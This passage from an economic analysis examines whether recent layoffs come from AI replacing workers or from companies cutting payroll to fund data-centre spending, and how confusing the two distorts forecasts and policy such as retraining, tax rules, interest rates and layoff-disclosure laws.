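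Because the comparison includes only five large builders, a problem at one company, such as Meta's losses on virtual reality, could shift the average by several points. Adding smaller cloud companies would help, as would following each builder over time, since their spending did not all rise in the same quarter. Reallocation should also produce deeper cuts at Oracle, which has weaker credit, than at Microsoft, which can borrow more easily. Substitution gives no reason to expect this difference.

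Outsiders could attempt a rough version now. Revelio's profiles give headcount by type of job, company accounts give capital spending, and earnings calls give some idea of which firms use AI. Outsiders still lack data on how much AI each kind of employee uses. The business-software company gave researchers that data from its tool logs, and the large technology companies could do the same.

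## How a wrong attribution distorts job forecasts

A forecaster has to decide what caused this year's layoffs before using them to predict future ones. Layoffs caused by AI substitution should increase as AI systems improve and more companies use them, whereas layoffs caused by capital reallocation should rise and fall with spending on data centres. The same number of layoffs today can therefore be followed by very different numbers in two years, depending on the cause.

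### How each cause changes over time

Substitution tends to build on itself. A company that has automated its invoicing has little reason to return that work to people, and next year's software may handle refunds too. Annual job cuts depend on how much new work AI takes over that year, so they would slow if AI stopped improving or if cheaper output brought in enough new orders to keep people busy.

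Layoffs from capital reallocation depend more on how fast capex grows than on how high it is. A firm that cut payroll to fund higher capex has no cash reason to cut again if capex then stays level. For reallocation to eliminate the same number of jobs every year, capex has to keep rising.

Job cuts from capital reallocation may not rise for long. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' cash capex to grow from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027 and $1.77 trillion in 2028, according to JRJ, a Chinese financial news site. Capex would therefore rise by $714 billion in 2027 but only $110 billion in 2028. If reallocation cuts were proportional to the increase, they would fall by 85% in 2028 even though capex would still be growing. Managers who care more about profit than cash could keep cutting for longer, because depreciation takes years to build up.

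The spending also depends increasingly on lenders. Until late 2025 the major AI companies paid for data centres almost entirely from retained earnings, but then their capex began to exceed their cash from operations and they raised over $100 billion of new debt, as Liberty Street Economics reports. If lenders pull back, companies may stop building and the reallocation cuts may end. But companies with contracts they can't cancel might first cut more staff to pay for them, so these layoffs could peak just as the boom starts to reverse. Local politics could also slow construction. In the November 2026 elections, voters sided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to J.P. Morgan figures in Cameron (2026), *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

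### An illustration with 100,000 layoffs

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose companies make 100,000 AI-related job cuts this year, 30,000 from substitution and 70,000 from reallocation. Suppose also that substitution cuts double every year while reallocation cuts stay flat.

| Yearly cuts | This year | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 30,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 |
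| Reallocation | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| True total | 100,000 | 130,000 | 190,000 | 310,000 |
| Forecast if all cuts were substitution | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Forecast if all cuts were reallocation | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| True total if the investment boom ends after 1 year | 100,000 | 130,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 |

A forecaster who attributes every cut to substitution predicts 400,000 cuts in two years, more than twice the true figure of 190,000. One who attributes them all to reallocation predicts 100,000, about half the true figure. If the boom ends, the true figure is 120,000, so the first forecast is more than three times the true figure and the second is 20,000 too low.

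The general formula for the number of cuts after *t* years is

cuts = *N* × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *g*ᵗ]

where *N* is this year's total, *s* is the share due to substitution and *g* is the factor by which substitution grows each year. With these numbers, every 10 percentage points of error in *s* moves the two-year forecast by 30,000 jobs. Over three years, the same error moves it by 70,000.

Extending the trend in total cuts without separating the causes doesn't solve the problem. A year earlier there would have been 15,000 substitution cuts and 70,000 reallocation cuts, or 85,000 in all. The total has since grown by about 18%, and two more years at that rate would give only 138,000. That forecast is too low because reallocation cuts stayed flat, so the total grew more slowly than substitution cuts did.

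New data can mislead forecasters too. The first forecaster expected 200,000 cuts after one year and sees 130,000. If they still believe that every cut is substitution, they will conclude that substitution is growing by 30% a year, when it is doubling. If the boom then ends, substitution doubles again the next year, from 60,000 to 120,000, but total cuts fall from 130,000 to 120,000. Anyone watching only the total would think AI was replacing fewer people.

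### The position in late 2026

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff economists, finds that AI's effects on the labour market are "small and somewhat mixed" so far. The economists see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but think "most of the transition is likely still ahead of us". Investment in data centres has already climbed sharply. Today's job figures therefore include much of whatever effect that investment has, but only the beginning of the effect of widespread AI use.

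Carollo and colleagues, who did most of the analysis in June 2026, cite an estimated 16% fall in employment among young workers in exposed jobs, as JRJ reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since more than halved that estimate for the most exposed occupations, so a forecaster who scales up the 16% figure starts from too large an effect.

### What recent forecasts rest on

Forecasters have used quite different evidence, so a wrong attribution affects some predictions much more than others.

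| Forecaster | Date | Prediction | Main input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | His judgement of what AI will be able to do |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2025 | AI displaces 6–7% of workers over the adoption period | Exposure scores and past job losses from new technology |
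| Goldman Sachs | October 2026 | AI displaces up to 9% of workers, and slower hiring lowers employment by another 3% | The same productivity assumption and decades of data on technology and jobs |
| Goldman Sachs | November 2026 | Layoffs stay low in 2027 and AI displacement grows afterwards | Official layoff figures and a forecast of economic growth |

Amodei's forecast assumes that job losses follow from AI's capability, so it accounts only for substitution. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so his forecast was wrong at the early end of its range, but its five years run until May 2030. He has since suggested that people will do more of whatever work AI leaves them. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". Demand for that remaining work could keep employment high even if he was right about the technology.

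Goldman's economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong used US Labor Department jobs data to estimate that AI could automate 25% of all work hours, according to Fortune (2026). They assumed that AI would eventually raise productivity by 15%, then used the historical link between productivity gains and job losses to estimate that 6–7% of jobs would be lost, or a bit over 0.4% for each point of productivity. They expected unemployment to rise by only about 0.6 points at its peak, because most displaced workers would find other work.

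Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that by October 2026 Briggs had raised the estimate to as much as 9%, still with a 15% rise in productivity. The increase must therefore come from how many jobs he expects to be lost for each point of productivity growth, or from whom he counts as displaced. In June he had said about 9% of workers would be "reallocated to new positions".

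The displacement estimate doesn't use layoff announcements, so a company that wrongly blames AI for its cuts can't distort it. The estimate also leaves out capital reallocation, so it is a poor guide to next year's layoffs at companies that build data centres. Forecasts based on executives' plans, such as the estimate of 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026, could include some reallocation if executives counted job cuts made to fund AI. These forecasts would also change whenever budgets did.

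Forecasts that extrapolate from announced cuts are the most vulnerable to wrong attribution. AI-attributed cuts more than quadrupled from 2024 to 2025. Growth at the same rate would have produced about 236,000 in 2026, but employers had announced only 142,393 by the end of November. Extrapolating from a single month is worse, since May's pace would give 463,000 such cuts a year and October's would give 15,000. Briggs noted that fears of imminent job losses peaked in the spring and then cooled, which matches the path of the announcements. Much of May's total may have come from capital reallocation, so both the alarm and the later calm may have had little to do with how much work AI was taking over.

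### Goldman Sachs's outlook for 2027

Goldman published its 2027 outlook for the United States on 15 November 2026. Its economists expect "a slightly softer low-hire, low-fire form of full employment" to last one more year, with economic growth of 2.4% and no recession. They expect AI displacement to have a larger effect in later years. They cite the low layoff rate as evidence that the feared layoff wave hasn't arrived. Lichtenberg reports that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record.

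The economy-wide layoff rate is a sensible input for a one-year forecast because it doesn't depend on what companies say about AI. But the layoffs at Meta or Oracle barely change it. Goldman can safely ignore those cuts if they were mostly capital reallocation. If they were mostly substitution, however, a wave of AI job losses may already have started at the companies with the best AI tools, and the national rate would be among the last measures to show it.

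Goldman's view of when job losses will come depends on Briggs's finding that automation eliminates jobs mostly during downturns. Across 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Here too, automation may be blamed for losses that the recession caused. Factory machine operators, for example, would lose jobs in a recession even without new machines, because people buy fewer goods. Routine jobs never regained their share of employment, which is evidence that automation eliminated them, but offshoring could produce the same result.

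Goldman expects global AI investment to rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *高盛预计2027年全球经济增长2.8%，通胀放缓或推动部分央行年内降息* (2026). Capital reallocation could therefore cause more layoffs at companies building AI infrastructure, even if Goldman is right that substitution will stay small in 2027. A sudden rise in layoffs at Oracle would not show that the substitution forecast was wrong. A rise in a year without a recession at banks and insurers that use AI heavily but don't build AI infrastructure would be much stronger evidence against it.

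Goldman Sachs's previous outlook shows how hard unemployment forecasts are to check. Its economist David Mericle expected the rate to stabilise at 4.5% in 2026, according to Market Realist. In February, his colleague Pierfrancesco Mei added that AI could raise it slightly (Sozzi 2026, *Goldman Sachs warns AI-fueled layoffs could raise the unemployment rate this year*). The rate instead fell from 4.6% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later.

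That doesn't mean AI had no effect. The labour force shrank by 1 million over the year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. If all 1 million were still looking, the rate would be about 4.6%, assuming a labour force of roughly 170 million. That is an extreme case, since many of them probably retired or left the country. But the missing half-point could have come from fewer people looking for work, even if AI displaced about as many workers as Mei expected.

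### What would happen if AI investment fell

If data-centre spending fell, reallocation layoffs should shrink, but the economy would lose some demand. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates how much, using FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy. Furman added to the model the amount by which spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend (1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026), and assumed that 75% of this excess went on imports. He then added the rise in share prices that came with the boom.

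| Effect by the third quarter of 2026 | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre spending alone | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data-centre spending and the stock-market boom | +0.6% | −0.3 points |

The effect of the spending is small because most of the equipment is imported and so adds little to American output. In the model, a fall works much like a rise in reverse. If the spending and the share gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman says this would be nothing like a recession, though he stresses that it is only one model.

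The AI boom has therefore probably lowered unemployment by more than AI displacement has raised it. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) reports an April estimate by the bank's economists that displacement had raised the rate by 0.1 percentage points. The two estimates come from different methods, but together suggest a net fall of about 0.2 points. A forecaster who takes low unemployment as evidence that AI isn't replacing workers would be relying on a boom that can end while the replacement continues.

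In Furman's model, the end of the boom would raise unemployment by about 0.3 points, or half a million people. Even if all 178,450 cuts that technology companies announced from January to November were reallocation, and all such cuts stopped, the weaker economy would put more people out of work than that would spare. A forecaster who thinks most tech layoffs are reallocation might overlook this and expect the end of the boom to be good for workers.

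The downturn could also speed up substitution. At Briggs's figure of 4% per point of unemployment, a 0.3-point rise would reduce employment in the disrupted occupations by an extra 1.2% over five years, and a recession that raised unemployment by 3 points would reduce it by an extra 12%. Furman's simulation leaves out AI's direct effects on productivity, so a forecaster has to add substitution separately.

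In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn also expects a slowdown but no contraction. He cites an estimate that households spend 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth. A $3 trillion fall in share values would cut spending by about $81 billion, while consumption is growing by 2.5% a year. He warns that a disorderly fall in markets would create uncertainty and lower demand further. New borrowing for data centres makes that risk more serious, because lenders would also take losses. *The AI boom had a really bad week* (Nam, 2026) reports that AI shares fell sharply in the third week of November, raising concerns about the financial system.

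Furman notes that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Crowding out would produce such a fall. If the AI boom ended and interest rates fell, some of that investment could return and bring jobs with it, but a count of tech layoffs would miss both the loss and the return of those jobs.

### Jobs that companies never fill

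Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and take few layoffs as a sign that AI is having little effect. In another invented example, a firm has 1,000 employees, about 100 of whom leave each year. AI takes over the work of 30 people in the first year, and that number doubles every year afterward. The firm has no extra work for anyone.

| Year | Jobs AI takes over | People who leave | People hired | People laid off |
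|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 240 | 100 | 0 | 140 |

Someone who watches only layoffs would see no effect from AI for two years. By the end of the third year, AI has eliminated 210 jobs, fewer than a tenth of them through layoffs. In the fourth year, layoffs rise sevenfold, although substitution only doubles, as it does every year. If a weak job market discouraged people from quitting and only 50 left each year, layoffs would start in the second year.

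The eventual total is also very hard to predict from small early numbers. Briggs's figure of about 9% of workers is roughly 15 million people over a decade. If the number displaced doubled every year, fewer than 15,000 of them would be displaced in the first year and about 450,000 in the first five years. But if the number grew by 20% a year from the same first year, the ten-year total would be only about 380,000. Forecasters need to know the growth rate, and they can't measure it from layoffs that mix substitution with reallocation.

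Goldman's own estimates do not yet show rapid growth in job losses from AI. Its economists put the net loss at about 16,000 jobs a month in April 2026 and about 11,000 in June. The two estimates may not cover the same industries, but if substitution were doubling every year, the second should have been higher.

Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* that in December 2025 Goldman's economists found AI's role in layoffs to be modest and unproven across the economy. Over the next eleven months, employers attributed 2.6 times as many cuts to AI as in all of 2025. That doesn't prove the economists wrong, since many of those cuts may have resulted from capital reallocation. A year later, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Dong wrote that AI's effect on the labour market had become "increasingly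 visible in recent months". She reached this conclusion soon after October's very low count of AI-attributed cuts. Her evidence includes high unemployment among young technology workers, which can rise without more layoffs.

A falling unemployment rate can also make a slowdown in hiring look like good news. In November 2026 employers cut 6,000 jobs, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, yet the rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. One economist quoted by Rainey called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that few people were left to hire. That may be part of the explanation, but employers struggling to find staff would normally raise pay, and wages grew 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%.

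AI substitution probably explains some of the missing hiring. In a June 2026 survey by GMAC, which runs the GMAT business-school entrance exam, one in three employers said they had replaced entry-level roles with AI instead of hiring, according to the Miami Herald. An employer that replaced a single role could answer yes, so the result doesn't show how many roles each employer replaced.

Attributing all weak hiring to AI would also overstate substitution. In Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market*, Briggs attributes the slowdown in job growth since mid-2025 to tariff uncertainty and a sharp fall in immigration. Hiring could therefore recover if trade policy settled, even as AI took over more work. Forecasters would then be wrong to take the recovery as evidence that AI had stopped replacing people.

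## How a wrong attribution distorts policy

A government that gets the cause of a layoff wrong can pay for the wrong remedy. If AI has taken over a job, the person who held it probably needs a different kind of work. If the employer cut the job to help pay for a data centre, other employers may still want the same skills, and the rules that make data centres cheap to build matter more. The table lists the main policy responses and the cause each one suits.

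| Response | Suits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Substitution | The old skill has lost its value |
| Wage insurance | Both | It replaces lost earnings whatever caused the loss |
| Tax on automated tasks | Substitution | A company that only moves money has automated nothing |
| Levy on AI companies' profits | Neither | It raises money but barely changes the reasons for cutting jobs |
| Slower tax write-offs for equipment | Mainly reallocation | They make moving money from wages to chips more expensive |
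| Lower interest rates | Neither, while investment is booming | They can offset weak demand, which isn't the problem in a boom |
| Unemployment insurance | Both | It pays people because they are out of work |

### Retraining and wage insurance

Congress has mostly proposed training. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from an AI policy institute, covers six federal bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, which mainly aimed to collect better data and prepare workers for changing needs. Training makes sense for a support agent whose customers' questions are now answered by a chatbot but, as Quartz points out, much less sense for someone whose job still needs doing.

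Even when AI really has replaced workers, nobody knows which skills will last. A support agent who began learning to program in 2022 would have finished just as junior software vacancies were shrinking. In a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr called the historical record of helping workers through such transitions "not encouraging."

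Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they take a worse-paid job. If someone who earned $120,000 finds work at $90,000, a scheme covering half the gap would pay $15,000 a year for a limited time. It suits layoffs caused by either AI substitution or capital reallocation, and it costs less after reallocation if people can find similar work at similar pay. The United States ran a version for workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade, but the Labor Department first had to certify that trade had contributed to the layoff. An AI scheme that copied this rule would depend on getting the cause right.

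### Taxes on AI and automation

A tax on automated tasks addresses only layoffs caused by substitution. It would correct the excess automation in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but a company that closes an events team to buy chips would owe nothing. If the tax relied on employers' own explanations, companies that had replaced people with software would have a reason to call the layoffs a budget shift.

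A tax on AI use is easier to collect, because AI companies already bill for it, but it might save few jobs. For the firm in the earlier example, with 100 programmers and an AI bill of $1 million a year, a 50% tax would cost $500,000, while cutting the 32 programmers it could do without would save $6.4 million in salaries. The tax would mostly discourage AI that is barely cheaper than people, although in the task model that is the kind of automation that hurts workers most.

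In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly proposed a different kind of levy. His Make AI Work for Americans Act would require the companies that benefit most from AI to pay into a new federal trust fund, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Supporters say in his office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) that the money would go to job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net.

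Such a levy may be a fair way to pay for help, but if it falls on profits, it won't discourage automation. It could even cause more cuts at a company that is short of cash. In the earlier worked example, the firm cut its payroll from 30 to 27 to keep free cash flow at 5. If it also owed a levy of 1 and kept building at the same pace, it would have to cut payroll to 26.

### Chips and wages in the tax code

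American companies deduct wages from taxable profit in the year they pay them. Since the July 2025 tax law, they can do the same with the full cost of chips, servers and other equipment, though they still deduct an ordinary building over 39 years. Income tax therefore treats equipment like wages, even though a chip lasts for years.

Suppose a company moves $10 million from wages to chips. If it had to deduct the chips in five equal yearly parts, it could deduct only $2 million in the first year, and at the 21% corporate rate its tax bill would rise by $1.68 million. With the immediate write-off, its income tax doesn't change. The company also saves up to $765,000 in payroll tax, because employers pay 7.65% on most wages and nothing on chips. (The saving is smaller for highly paid engineers, since the Social Security part of the tax stops at $184,500 of pay.)

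In the long run the payroll tax matters more than the write-off. Without the write-off, a company would still get the same deductions, only later, so at an interest rate of 7% the write-off is worth only about $2.60 for every $100 of chips. But it leaves the company with $16.80 more cash in the first year, which matters a lot to managers watching free cash flow.

The write-off mainly helps the companies that build data centres. A bank that rents AI has always been able to deduct the fees immediately, so it gains only if cloud companies pass on some of their savings. Ending the write-off would therefore discourage reallocation more than substitution.

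Ending the full first-year deduction for equipment could also lead to job losses at first. For each $50 billion of equipment, a company with enough taxable profit pays $8.4 billion less tax in the first year than it would with five-year deductions. That is more than the $5.3 billion a year that Meta's May layoffs save. A company that had already signed contracts for its data centres would lose the tax saving and still have to pay for the construction, which could lead managers to consider payroll cuts. Applying the change only to new orders would avoid most of this problem. A lower payroll tax would make employees cheaper relative to both AI and chips, but the government would lose revenue on millions of jobs that were never at risk.

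### A recruiter sent to retrain

These policies can target the wrong cause. In a hypothetical case, a technology company dismisses a recruiter who earns $120,000 and spends the money on chips. No AI system does her work. Her former colleagues take over the vacancies she was handling and fill them more slowly.

The government treats the recruiter as a victim of automation and pays $15,000 for a one-year course in data analysis. She finishes it and takes a junior job at $80,000, a third less than she earned before. Employers have also gone without an experienced recruiter for a year. She would have done better with help finding another recruiting job, and with unemployment benefits while she looked.

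Meanwhile the company's tax incentives have not changed. It deducts the full $120,000 of chips in the first year, just as it deducted her salary, and it saves about $9,000 in payroll tax. If it had to deduct the chips over five years, the switch would have raised its first-year tax bill by about $20,000. Next year it can make the same choice about another recruiter, and officials may take that dismissal as a sign that they need to fund more courses.

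Blaming capital reallocation for a layoff that AI substitution caused is just as harmful. If software now does a recruiter's work of screening applicants and scheduling interviews, job-search help directs her to vacancies that are disappearing. Changing the tax on chips wouldn't bring her job back either, and a retraining course might have been the right choice.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve can raise employment by cutting interest rates when people are out of work because spending is weak, but rate cuts can't restore demand for skills that employers no longer need. Barr called the first problem cyclical and the second structural, and warned that policymakers could find it hard to tell them apart in real time. He added that some parts of the labour market might change structurally while others did not.

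Suppose unemployment rises from 4% to 5%, or by about 1.7 million people. Half of them lost their jobs because customers were spending less, and half because AI took over their work. Lower interest rates could bring back jobs for the first half. If the Fed kept cutting rates to get unemployment back to 4%, employers would compete for workers with the skills they still needed, and wages and prices would rise. If the Fed assumed that the whole rise was permanent, it would leave about 850,000 people out of work whom it could have helped.

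Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, raised the first of these dangers in February. In a productivity boom, she said, a rise in unemployment may not mean that the economy has spare capacity, so the Fed might be unable to lower unemployment without adding to inflation (Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel*). She thought education and workforce policies might suit the problem better.

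Reallocation doesn't fit either of Barr's categories well. The skills may still be in demand, but the layoffs happen while spending is strong, partly because of the data centres. In September Cook said AI seemed to be adding to inflation in the short term, as construction drew on labour and energy that the rest of the economy uses. She also said the Fed's tools were "too blunt to target narrow sectors" (Irwin (2026), in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). That month the Fed raised its policy rate by a quarter of a point. Inflation had been 3.4% in August, well above the 2% target (Saphir (2026), in *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*).

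Higher interest rates could slow data-centre construction and so remove one reason for the layoffs. But they would also raise borrowing costs, which would hurt companies with weaker credit, such as Oracle, more than Meta, and could lead those companies to cut more staff. Lower rates would ease that pressure, but they would also make data centres cheaper to build and add to inflation.

If the boom ended, interest-rate cuts would become much more useful. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, said in November that disappointing returns on AI investment could lower share prices, slow the economy and raise unemployment (Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). Layoffs in such a slump would come largely from weak demand. A Fed that had spent two years attributing tech layoffs to automation might attribute these to automation too and cut rates too late.

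### What employers would have to report

Better reporting could help governments avoid these mistakes, but most of the proposed rules cover only substitution, or don't separate the two causes.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What the employer discloses | Does it cover reallocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notice | In use since March 2025 | Whether technological innovation or automation contributed | Probably not |
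| California's SB 951 | Signed, applies from July 2027 | Displacement that AI causes by replacing or automating jobs | No |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in Congress | Layoffs, unfilled jobs, hires and retraining due to AI | Not for layoffs or unfilled jobs |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Introduced in Congress | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Possibly, mixed with substitution |
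| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft | Whether AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff | Possibly, mixed with substitution |

The Clarity Act is the most detailed bill. Senators introduced it in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies to Publicly Report AI Job Loss Under Bipartisan Bill* (2025). Representative Steven Horsford and two colleagues introduced a House version in June 2026 (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). Congress has not passed either version.

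Under the House text, listed companies and federal agencies would report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and the department would publish the results within another 30 days. The reports would include jobs that employers chose not to refill because of AI, so they would capture some of the workforce reductions that layoff counts miss. The department would decide which private companies had to report.

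The weakness of the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is its definition of an AI layoff, which covers people whose dismissal is "substantially due to the replacement or automation" of their functions by AI. Workplace Privacy Report (2025) describes a similar test in the Senate version. Zuckerberg blamed Meta's May layoffs on computing costs and not on AI tools, so the company could truthfully have reported none of them as AI layoffs. The official figures would then have shown no effect of AI at the company that has most openly linked its job cuts to AI spending.

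California's law has the same gap. SB 951 applies when AI or other automated technology "wholly or substantially" causes displacement by replacing or automating jobs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It adds the disclosure to the notices that employers must already give before mass layoffs and leaves the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged (Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*), so a company that shrinks by leaving jobs unfilled would have nothing to disclose. The governor's office announcement, published as Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), describes the law more loosely as covering layoffs "caused by an AI system". Readers who rely on that description could take a low count of such layoffs to mean that AI spending had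 led to few job losses.

The other two federal proposals have the opposite problem. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the PREPARE Act, from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, would make employers disclose whether AI was "a factor" in a mass layoff. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan use the phrase "a substantial factor" for their draft. Under either wording, an employer could say yes because AI took over the work or because the company cut jobs to free up money for AI. Challenger's AI category can also include both kinds of cut.

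### Wording that would separate the causes

A better rule would make employers report, for each mass layoff, how many of the jobs fall into each of these groups:

- (a) An AI system already in use does most of the job's tasks. The employer names the system and the date it came into use.
- (b) The employer expects an AI system to do most of the job's tasks later, and gives the date.
- (c) The employer cut the job wholly or partly to free money for AI systems, chips or data centres, whether or not AI can do the tasks.
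- (d) None of the above.

The employer would count a job in every group that applied and report how many jobs it counted more than once. A year later it would report whether AI, remaining staff, contractors or nobody was doing the work.

Salesforce's support jobs would mostly belong in (a) and Procter & Gamble's in (b). Meta's May layoffs would belong in (c). Some of them would perhaps also belong in (b), given Meta's plan to hand work to agents.

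Employers could still misreport. Money is fungible, so a finance chief can always say that savings on salaries paid for something other than chips, and an employer that wanted to avoid attention could put every job in (d). Many probably would, since not one New York employer had cited AI by December. The report after a year would be harder to distort because it concerns who does the work, not why managers made a decision. Officials could also compare it with other records. Roll Call reports that Liya Palagashvili, a labour policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, told senators that wage records should include each worker's occupation. Officials could then see whether a company that said AI had replaced its recruiters was hiring recruiters again.

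If the Clarity Act passed, the Labor Department might be able to add group (c) without a new law, because the House text lets it collect other information about AI's effects on jobs. Companies could challenge this by arguing that a budget decision isn't an effect of AI, and they would also object to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 because of its compliance costs and possible penalties, and a four-part report with a follow-up would take more work.

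### Help that doesn't depend on the cause

Unemployment insurance pays people whatever the reason for the layoff, which is an advantage when the reason is hard to establish or when, as at company C in the earlier example, two causes were both necessary. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and it suggests strengthening unemployment insurance. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would double the length of benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumped (CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026)).

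The objection is that such help costs more and reaches many people whom AI didn't affect. At $400 a week, 26 extra weeks cost $10,400 per person. If 100,000 people who had lost their jobs to AI used all 26 weeks, the cost would be about $1 billion. If a million unemployed people did, including those 100,000, it would be about $10 billion, and nine-tenths of the money would go to people who had lost their jobs for other reasons. They need an income too, but a government with $10 billion to spend on AI's effects could instead give the 100,000 much more generous help, if it could identify them. A scheme that relied on employers to identify them, as New York's notices do, might not pay anyone.

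Wyden's trigger limits the cost because the extra weeks begin only if unemployment jumps. But it would not have helped people laid off by technology companies in 2026, when the national unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. A trigger based on unemployment in each industry or state would start the extra weeks sooner after concentrated layoffs, and still wouldn't require anyone to decide what caused them.

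Benefits also do little for the young people whom companies never hired, since most lack the work history to qualify. A payroll-tax exemption for first jobs would help them whether AI was doing the work or companies had moved the money to AI, but employers would get much of the tax savings for people they would have hired anyway.
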